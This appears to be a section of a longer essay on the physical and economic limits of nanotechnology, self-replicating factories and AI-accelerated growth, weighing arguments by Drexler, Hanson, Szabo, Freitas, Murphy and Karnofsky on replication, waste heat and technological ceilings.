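Thinking a million times faster would speed up the work hardly more than thinking a thousand times faster, unless experiments are a very small share of it. A tenfold speed-up would still matter a great deal. Hanson guessed in *My Critique Of Drexler* that full nanotechnology was one to three centuries away at the usual pace, and a tenfold speed-up would cut this to 10 to 30 years.

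Drexler anticipated the objection and argues that engineers run so many experiments because ordinary materials are hard to predict. Nobody can calculate exactly how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, because its tiny cracks depend on how the factory processed it. Atomically precise parts would all be alike, so designers could calculate more and test less. Assemblers could also build a microscopic apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once.

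Running experiments side by side doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. A design that needs a thousand such steps would take about a week at ten minutes a step, but nearly three years at a day a step, which is closer to the usual pace of laboratory work. Drexler's reply is therefore a good one if assemblers already exist, but it has little bearing on building the first one, when researchers have only slow microscopes and ordinary chemistry.

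Chip making has a similar delay. If a new process takes six years to reach high volume, and construction and start-up take three of those years, instant design would only halve the wait.

### Closing the last one per cent

Whether a small machine can copy itself at all is an open question. Drexler estimates copying times by counting atoms and operations per second. *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing* (Szabo, 1994) reports an objection from Tim May, a former Intel physicist. May argues that a designer would have to produce a machine that works correctly in every one of perhaps trillions of physical states between the raw molecules and the finished copy. A bacterium solves a problem of this kind with thousands of chemical reactions, which biologists had not fully mapped by 1994.

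Szabo adds that even bacteria are not self-sufficient, because they depend on other organisms for food. He suggests that lichen, which grows slowly, may be the simplest organism that comes close. He suspects that speed and generality trade off, so the fastest molecular machines would make only one class of product and could not copy themselves.

Szabo worries that a replicator might not be able to make its last few parts. Every part needs a machine that can make it, and every part of that machine needs one too. If a replicator can make 99% of its parts, the equipment added to make the other 1% may itself need more new parts than it supplies. He thinks there might be no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms that can copy itself.

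Freitas and Merkle face versions of this problem in their own assembler design. If they enlarge the assembler, it takes in more molecules and more errors, radiation damage becomes common, and the surface that admits fuel and materials shrinks relative to the volume. If they make it smaller, its arms become less stiff and it misreads its control signals more often. They propose remedies for most of these problems, such as folding the intake surface like the lining of the gut or adding error correction, but each remedy adds parts that the assembler must also be able to make.

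The design calls for discarding any assembler that contains an error. According to Freitas and Merkle, an assembler weighs about 4 × 10^-15 kilograms, which is roughly 200 billion atoms if it is mostly carbon. If an assembler built copies of itself one atom at a time, fewer than one placement in about two trillion could fail for 90% of the copies to be free of errors. CBN's best-tested carbon placement fails about once in fifteen attempts.

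Szabo also gives the best reply to his own objection. Software that imitates evolution could search far more designs than any team of engineers, and diamond-like structures are simple enough to describe to a computer. Self-replicating life also arose within a few hundred million years without a designer, which suggests that there may be many solutions. This is more reassuring for replicators made of protein and RNA than for diamond ones, which have a much narrower range of possible parts.

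Drexler's later factory designs ease the problem, because each device can do just one job and people can supply pure chemicals. But a factory that copies itself completely must still be able to make every device it contains.

### Hanson's case for trade

Hanson doubts that anyone would want a self-sufficient factory. In his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, he argues that futurists tend to imagine small groups that make everything they need, as our tribal ancestors did. Modern economies became rich through specialization, because specialists who work near each other improve their specialities much faster. A group that made its own chips, power and materials would have to match the best supplier of each or fall behind a rival that bought them.

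This argument is strong for ordinary technology, and particularly for design, because a small group would have to make all its own discoveries while everyone else could draw on the whole world's. The argument is weaker if the researchers are machines that the group can copy. A million copied engineers could specialise in different areas, although they would all start with the same training and blind spots.

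In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, Hanson accepts that the first commercial or military power to build a local plant that can copy itself within a year could gain a large and sudden cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on how expensive manufacturing had been before, and its suddenness on how long the plant took to copy itself.

### Energy and heat

A population of replicators that doubled every few minutes would soon run short of energy or overheat. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculates these limits for the most extreme case, in which machines turn the world's living matter into copies of themselves, to find out whether anyone would notice in time to stop them.

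Freitas estimates that the smallest practical replicator would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. Moving its arms a hundred times faster might cut this to one second, but the extra heat and errors would probably make that impossible. For heat, he uses Drexler's figure of about 100 million joules for each kilogram built by methods that don't aim to save energy.

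At those rates, each kilogram of replicators gives off a megawatt. Starting from one kilogram, 24 doublings would take 40 minutes and produce about 17,000 tonnes of machines, which would use energy as fast as the whole world economy does now. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts humanity's energy use at less than a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the machines could double only another 13 or 14 times before their energy use matched that sunlight.

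Once heat limits the total power, the population can no longer grow exponentially. A fixed amount of power builds a fixed number of kilograms a second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In one of Freitas's examples, the limit is an average surface temperature of 27°C. Starting from a single replicator, the population would reach that limit after about 95 doublings, in under three hours. The remaining 17 or so doublings would take seven months. If the limit were instead about 4°C of warming, conversion would take about 20 months.

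Better chemistry would relax the limit. Drexler thinks that nearly reversible reactions might release only 100,000 joules per kilogram, a thousand times less, though Freitas knew of no design that could do this. Early machines would probably be much less efficient. Freitas and Merkle calculate that their first assembler would use 3.8 billion to 15 billion joules per kilogram. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a kilogram of copies would cost roughly $100 to $400.

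Replicators that had to collect their own sunlight would multiply far more slowly than Drexler's 1,000 seconds. He expects a ten-kilogram roll of solar film to cover hundreds of square metres. At 20 square metres per kilogram, with average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre and an efficiency of one-fifth, each kilogram of film supplies 800 watts and takes about a day and a half to collect 100 million joules. That is still extremely fast for a factory, but 125 times slower than the mechanical limit.

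These limits constrain the number of machines much more than the speed of design. One terawatt, about a sixteenth of the world's present energy use, could run some 67,000 of Drexler's 15-megawatt design machines. If each did the work of a million engineers, together they would equal 67 billion engineers working around the clock. Research would have enough thinkers long before heat stopped the copying.

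### Robot factories without nanotechnology

A self-replicating machine can be as large as a system of factories. Factories already make nearly everything that factories contain, but they still need human labour. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that growth could come in three stages. First, workers following instructions from AI might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Second, if AI did all the thinking and robots did all the manual work, present-day technology could copy itself about once a year. Nanotechnology would follow in the third stage.

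The number of robots has actually grown much more slowly. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, the latest doubling took six years. People built those robots to meet demand, so the figure does not show how fast robots could build each other.

Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* also arrives at roughly one doubling a year, by a different method. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.) The paper uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. Economists can use them to calculate how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to produce more of the same goods. If labour were free and the economy reinvested its output, those quantities would determine how fast it could grow.

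Hanson's objection largely doesn't apply to this version of the argument, because here a whole economy copies itself, with all its specialists and trade. But this version also no longer supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that one small group could get far ahead of everyone else, unless that group controlled a large country.

Estimates of how quickly a factory could copy itself vary widely. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, whose author admits to knowing little physics, cites Carl Feynman's claim that robotic factories could double every five weeks. One reader replied with a guess that a machine shop would take about five years to make the contents of another, excluding electronics and a few special materials. A five-week doubling time would allow 104 doublings in ten years, compared with two for a five-year doubling time.

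Energy would again set a limit. In a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, another reader objected that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself faster than its panels supply the energy to do so. If the panels take a year to generate the energy used to build both themselves and the factory, the factory cannot copy itself much more than once a year. Even annual doubling would reach the limit for solar power on Earth within 12 years, because the 3,000-fold increase in energy that Forethought allows for is less than 12 doublings.

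Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, argue that the case for recursive improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software, and discuss doubling times as short as a week. The argument has some merit, since a factory that builds a second factory has doubled its capacity even if nobody has had a new idea, but that gain is in quantity. *The Industrial Explosion* projects that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles, as producers learn from experience. If robots started by doubling every year and this pattern continued, growth would run away after about 1.4 to 7 years. The pattern comes from past manufacturing, though, and nobody has observed it at such speeds.

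### Feedback loops without replicators

AI can speed up design without replicators. Forethought describes three feedback loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. Self-replicating factories would directly affect only the third.

The software loop needs no new factories, so it could run fastest. Forethought measures its potential in effective compute, in which halving the operations a program needs counts the same as doubling the hardware. It starts from an estimate that a person learns everything they know using about 10^24 brain operations. In March 2025 it guessed that training GPT-6 would take about 10^29, so software could improve by five orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as the brain. Better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's might add another four to ten, for a total of nine to fifteen and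 a midpoint of about twelve.

That is 40 doublings, or about 12 orders of magnitude, compared with about six for chip technology and five for chip production on Earth. The software estimate is by far the least certain of the three, because it depends on assuming that an operation in a computer is worth as much as one in a brain, and because no physical law like Landauer's sets its upper limit.

A computer can test new software without waiting for physical experiments, but an AI that designed molecular tools would have to try each one on a surface cooled to 4 kelvin, at least until its simulations could predict which bond would break.

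## Whether technology as a whole has a ceiling

Faster design would bring technology to its limits sooner without raising them, so the long-run outlook depends on what the limits are. Physics sets several limits on computers. It is harder to say whether technology as a whole has a ceiling, partly because people mean different things by the question. They may be asking whether a quantity such as engine efficiency has a maximum, whether progress must slow down, or whether inventors will run out of useful things to design.

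### Drexler's law and technological maturity

Drexler's maxim that physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law presupposes that such limits exist. *Engines of Creation* gives a short argument that they do. A device's properties depend on how its atoms are arranged, and quantum mechanics allows only a finite number of arrangements. So for any clearly defined goal, at least one arrangement must be the best or tied for best, and progress toward that goal stops permanently once engineers reach it.

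The argument works for a fixed amount of matter in a fixed space, but it doesn't locate the limit. If a speck of material has a million atomic positions and each can hold any of ten elements, there are 10^1,000,000 possible specks. One of them must conduct heat best, but nobody could find it by trying them all.

Drexler expects simple goals to have simple solutions. He estimates that the strongest possible material would be about ten times as strong as the strongest steel wire, and that heat would tear apart any solid at around 4,000°C under ordinary pressure. A tenfold gain is just over three doublings, whereas the cost of computing halved more than forty times between 1850 and 2006. Building "the best possible computer" is a much vaguer goal, because it depends on what people want to compute and on the cost of energy, materials and time.

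Drexler argues that new physics is unlikely to move these limits, because physicists can now explain atoms under nearly all the conditions that engineers can create. Physics was less complete in 1894, when Albert Michelson declared that future discoveries would be found in the sixth decimal place. Nobody could then explain why a desk is solid and air is not, and within about forty years physicists had discovered radioactivity, relativity and quantum mechanics. A new stable particle would give engineers another building material, but it would not change the laws that govern the existing ones. New science can also reveal new limits, as relativity did with the speed of light.

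The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed that technology will reach its limits. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises his idea that people will eventually obtain every capability physics allows, provided that research does not stop. Bostrom calls the end point technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable.

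The proviso matters. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* groups possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity, and research could stop well short of maturity in at least the first two. The conjecture also gives no date, so failure to develop a particular technology could never refute it. Some capabilities may be physically possible but cost more than anyone will ever pay.

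### Technologies that have stopped improving

Heat engines are the classic case of a technology close to a physical bound. They turn part of the heat that flows from a hot place to a cold one into work. The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that this share has a maximum, which in modern terms is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. A gas-fired power station that burns fuel at 1,600°C on a 15°C day has a limit of 85%. The best stations convert about 64%, using the exhaust of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. A perfect engine would therefore get only a third more electricity from the same fuel. Burning the fuel at 2,000°C would raise the limit to just 87%. An engine that reached the limit would also have to run infinitely slowly, so useful engines will always fall short.

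The physicist Tom Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, gives two more examples. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, so perfect ones would do at most 25% more work with the same electricity. LED lamps give about ten times as much light per watt as incandescent bulbs and are within a factor of three of the limit for white light. If lighting efficiency kept improving by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century, it would reach that limit in 48 years.

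Airliners stopped getting faster for economic reasons. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at 900 kilometres an hour or slightly more, and new airliners fly at about the same speed. Concorde carried passengers at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, so faster airliners are physically possible. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets. Its sonic boom also kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Airlines decided that few passengers would pay for the time saved.

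Physics contributed to that decision by making speed expensive, but cheaper fuel or quieter aircraft could reverse it. No such change could raise a motor's efficiency above 100%. Coal-fired electricity stopped getting cheaper for both physical and economic reasons, as efficiency levelled off and construction costs rose.

Even a technology at a physical limit can improve in other ways. A motor that is 90% efficient can still become lighter, quieter and cheaper.

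### Waste heat from growing energy use

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy uses this to calculate how long energy use could keep growing. He sets the heat arriving from the Sun and from human activity equal to the heat radiated, which gives a surface temperature of

T = [(F(1 − α) + p)/4σ]^(1/4) + 33.

Here F is the sunlight reaching the Earth, 1,360 watts per square metre, and α is the fraction of it that the Earth reflects, 29%. The term p is human power use divided by the area of the Earth's disc as seen from the Sun. The constant σ relates temperature to radiation, and the 33 degrees are the warming from greenhouse gases, which Murphy holds fixed.

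World energy use is about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). Murphy assumes growth of 2.3% a year, slightly below the usual rate over the past century. His formula then gives:

| Years of growth | Energy use | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 terawatts | 0.09°C |
| 200 | 1,800 terawatts | 0.9°C |
| 300 | 18,000 terawatts | 9°C |
| 400 | 180,000 terawatts | 65°C |

The surface would reach the boiling point of water after a little over 400 years. At about the same time, energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. After 1,300 years it would exceed the Sun's entire output.

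Solar panels would delay the warming, because they mostly capture sunlight that would have heated the ground anyway. But they could not supply more energy than the sunlight that arrives, and demand would exceed that limit at about the same time. Nuclear fusion would avoid the shortage but would still produce heat.

The calculation is a convincing case against 400 years of growth at this rate, but it has little bearing on the next hundred. Waste heat would warm the planet by less than a tenth of a degree in a century. Energy use would have to grow by about 10% a year to boil the oceans by then. Murphy also overstates how much waste heat matters today. He puts it at a tenth of the heat imbalance behind climate change, but he compares a figure for the Earth's disc with one for its whole surface, which is four times as large. Spread over the whole surface, waste heat is about a thirtieth of the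 imbalance.

Murphy does not expect energy use to get anywhere near these levels. He thinks its growth will probably end within decades, as fossil fuels run down and population levels off. The evidence for such a practical limit is much less certain than the formula for heat.

The best-known forecast of such limits is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used computer models of population, industry, resources and pollution. Most of the model runs ended in collapse before 2100, even when the modellers doubled the available resources and assumed extensive recycling. Murphy notes that the world has not since departed significantly from the runs that end in collapse.

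Drexler objects that models of this kind leave out major inventions. He heard an example at a 1981 MIT seminar, where Mihajlo Mesarovic, who co-wrote a follow-up report, described a model of the next century. When asked whether it allowed for even one future breakthrough comparable to electric power or computers, Mesarovic answered "No." A model that leaves out inventions can project what would happen without them, but it isn't evidence that none will arrive. Drexler also cannot assume that a particular invention will arrive before a particular resource runs short.

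### More economies than atoms

Economic output can grow faster than energy use, because people also pay for things that need little energy, such as counselling or art. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, therefore looks for a limit on output itself. At 2% growth a year, output doubles every 35 years and would be about 3 × 10^70 times today's after 8,200 years. Nobody could leave our galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light, and the galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

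Growth of 2% a year makes the economy only about seven times larger over a century, so this limit is even more remote than Murphy's. But Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in about 20.

Those two dates are too late, because nobody could reach most of the galaxy's atoms by then. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms. An economy that doubled every year would grow to the equivalent of one present-day economy per atom of the Earth in 166 years, and one that doubled every month would do so in 14. To reach that size within a century, the economy would have to double about every seven months. If that growth were physical, it would run out of energy long before it ran out of atoms.

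Spreading into space could not sustain exponential growth either. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, point out that the matter within reach can grow at most in proportion to t³, where t is the time since expansion began, because the frontier expands no faster than light. Growth in proportion to t³ has a rate of 3/t. After 150 years of expansion at the speed of light, the volume within reach would be growing by 2% a year, and after 10,000 years by 0.03%.

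### Value without more matter

One objection is that value need not depend on the amount of matter, because a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. Sandberg and Manheim agree that people can keep organising matter into better forms. But they calculate that even if people turned the whole galaxy into human beings, each producing 10^100 dollars of value a year, growth over 100,000 years would average only about 0.3% a year.

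In a follow-up, Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, imagines one second so good that it is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. If every atom in the galaxy were a person who enjoyed a full year of such seconds, 2% growth would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (He says 9,150, having counted ten times too many seconds in a year, but an error of that size hardly matters over so long a period.)

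Karnofsky concedes that this does not prove such growth impossible. He argues that a civilisation able to create so much value would have to understand very well what people value and how to provide it. It would then probably approach the limit quickly instead of improving by 2% a year for thousands of years. This argument is plausible but speculative, since nobody can measure value across such different worlds.

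Murphy raises a problem that could arrive much sooner. If energy and materials stopped growing when they made up half of the economy, while everything else kept total output growing by 2.3% a year, their share would fall to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. People would then spend almost none of their income on food and energy. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because everyone needs them and one rich person could buy the whole supply and raise the price.

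The conclusion depends on how small the physical share can become. If it cannot fall below 25%, the economy can at most double after physical growth ends, which takes about 30 years. If the floor is 1%, the economy can grow at most fiftyfold, which takes about 170 years. Murphy offers the 25% floor as an illustration and calls it arbitrary.

History gives some reason to expect a low floor. Farming makes up only about 1% of the US economy, although everyone has to eat. Air is even more essential, and it is free because there is more than anyone can use. Murphy could fairly reply that food became cheap while farmers were producing more of it, and that something in fixed supply would not become cheap in the same way if everyone wanted more of it.

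### Combinations of ideas

Paul Romer, whose growth model assumed that progress never gets harder, has argued that people will not run out of ideas because even a few ingredients can be combined in so many ways. With 100 ingredients, each either included or left out, there are about 10^30 possible mixtures. Someone who had tested a million mixtures a second since the Big Bang would have tried about one in every three million.

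The economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model on a similar idea in 1998. In his model, new ideas come from pairing old ones, so the number of pairs to try grows roughly as the square of the number of ideas. If there are 100 ideas and 1% of pairs produce a useful new one, testing all 4,950 pairs in the first round yields about 50 new ideas. After five rounds there are about 2,000 ideas, and growth is still speeding up.

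By the sixth round, there are almost 1.9 million new pairs to test. If testing each pair took one researcher a year, a society with 100,000 researchers would need 19 years. Weitzman concluded that growth eventually depends on how many combinations people have the resources to develop, because the supply of untried ones becomes practically unlimited.

This is strong evidence that inventors will always have something to try, but much weaker evidence that progress will stay fast, since most combinations are useless and the good ones may be hard to find. If the quality of designs follows a bell curve and researchers pick them at random, the best of a thousand designs is typically 3.2 standard deviations better than average, the best of a million 4.9 and the best of a billion 6.1. Each thousandfold increase in effort adds less than the one before. Researchers search far more cleverly than this,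 but their productivity has still fallen in chips, crops and medicine.

### Things that people once called impossible

Optimists also point to the long history of people wrongly calling things impossible. The Foresight Institute observes that experts dismissed heavier-than-air flight and later flight to the Moon. In both cases, they confused the limits of their own technology with the limits of what is possible.

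Drexler accepts that such mistakes are common but thinks they reveal little about the firmest limits. People once spoke of a sound barrier that aircraft might never break, yet bullets and the tips of whips already moved faster than sound. But nobody has seen anything travel faster than light, and protons in accelerators get ever closer to its speed without passing it. A claim of impossibility deserves more trust when it follows from a well-tested law and nothing in nature violates it.

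Drexler adds that no experiment can prove something impossible everywhere and forever, so any such claim depends on a general theory that might be wrong. The Foresight Institute still thinks it unwise to bet against present science, and expects that nobody will ever make a cable twice as strong as diamond.

### Efficiency, variety and pace

Drexler compares engineering to chess. The board has 64 squares and the rules are fixed, but players will never exhaust the possible games. Similarly, engineers could design new electric motors indefinitely for different vehicles, tools and toys without making any of them more than 100% efficient. The supply of new designs can therefore be endless even when a measured quantity, such as efficiency, has a ceiling.

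Drexler thinks the idea of a ceiling stops being useful in fields where standards change. Nobody can say how close music is to its limit, because people value a new piece partly for being different from the old ones. He counts mathematics and software as similar cases, although Landauer's limit still applies to programs that erase information.

Progress can also slow down without any ceiling, as it would in chips if the number of researchers stopped growing. Airliner speeds stopped rising altogether, far below any physical limit.

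A ceiling also doesn't determine how quickly technology approaches it, as Hanson argues about Drexler's calculations in *My Critique Of Drexler*. If materials can become ten times stronger, as Drexler estimates, they would reach that limit in 13 years at 20% improvement a year, 116 years at 2%, or about 1,150 years at 0.2%.
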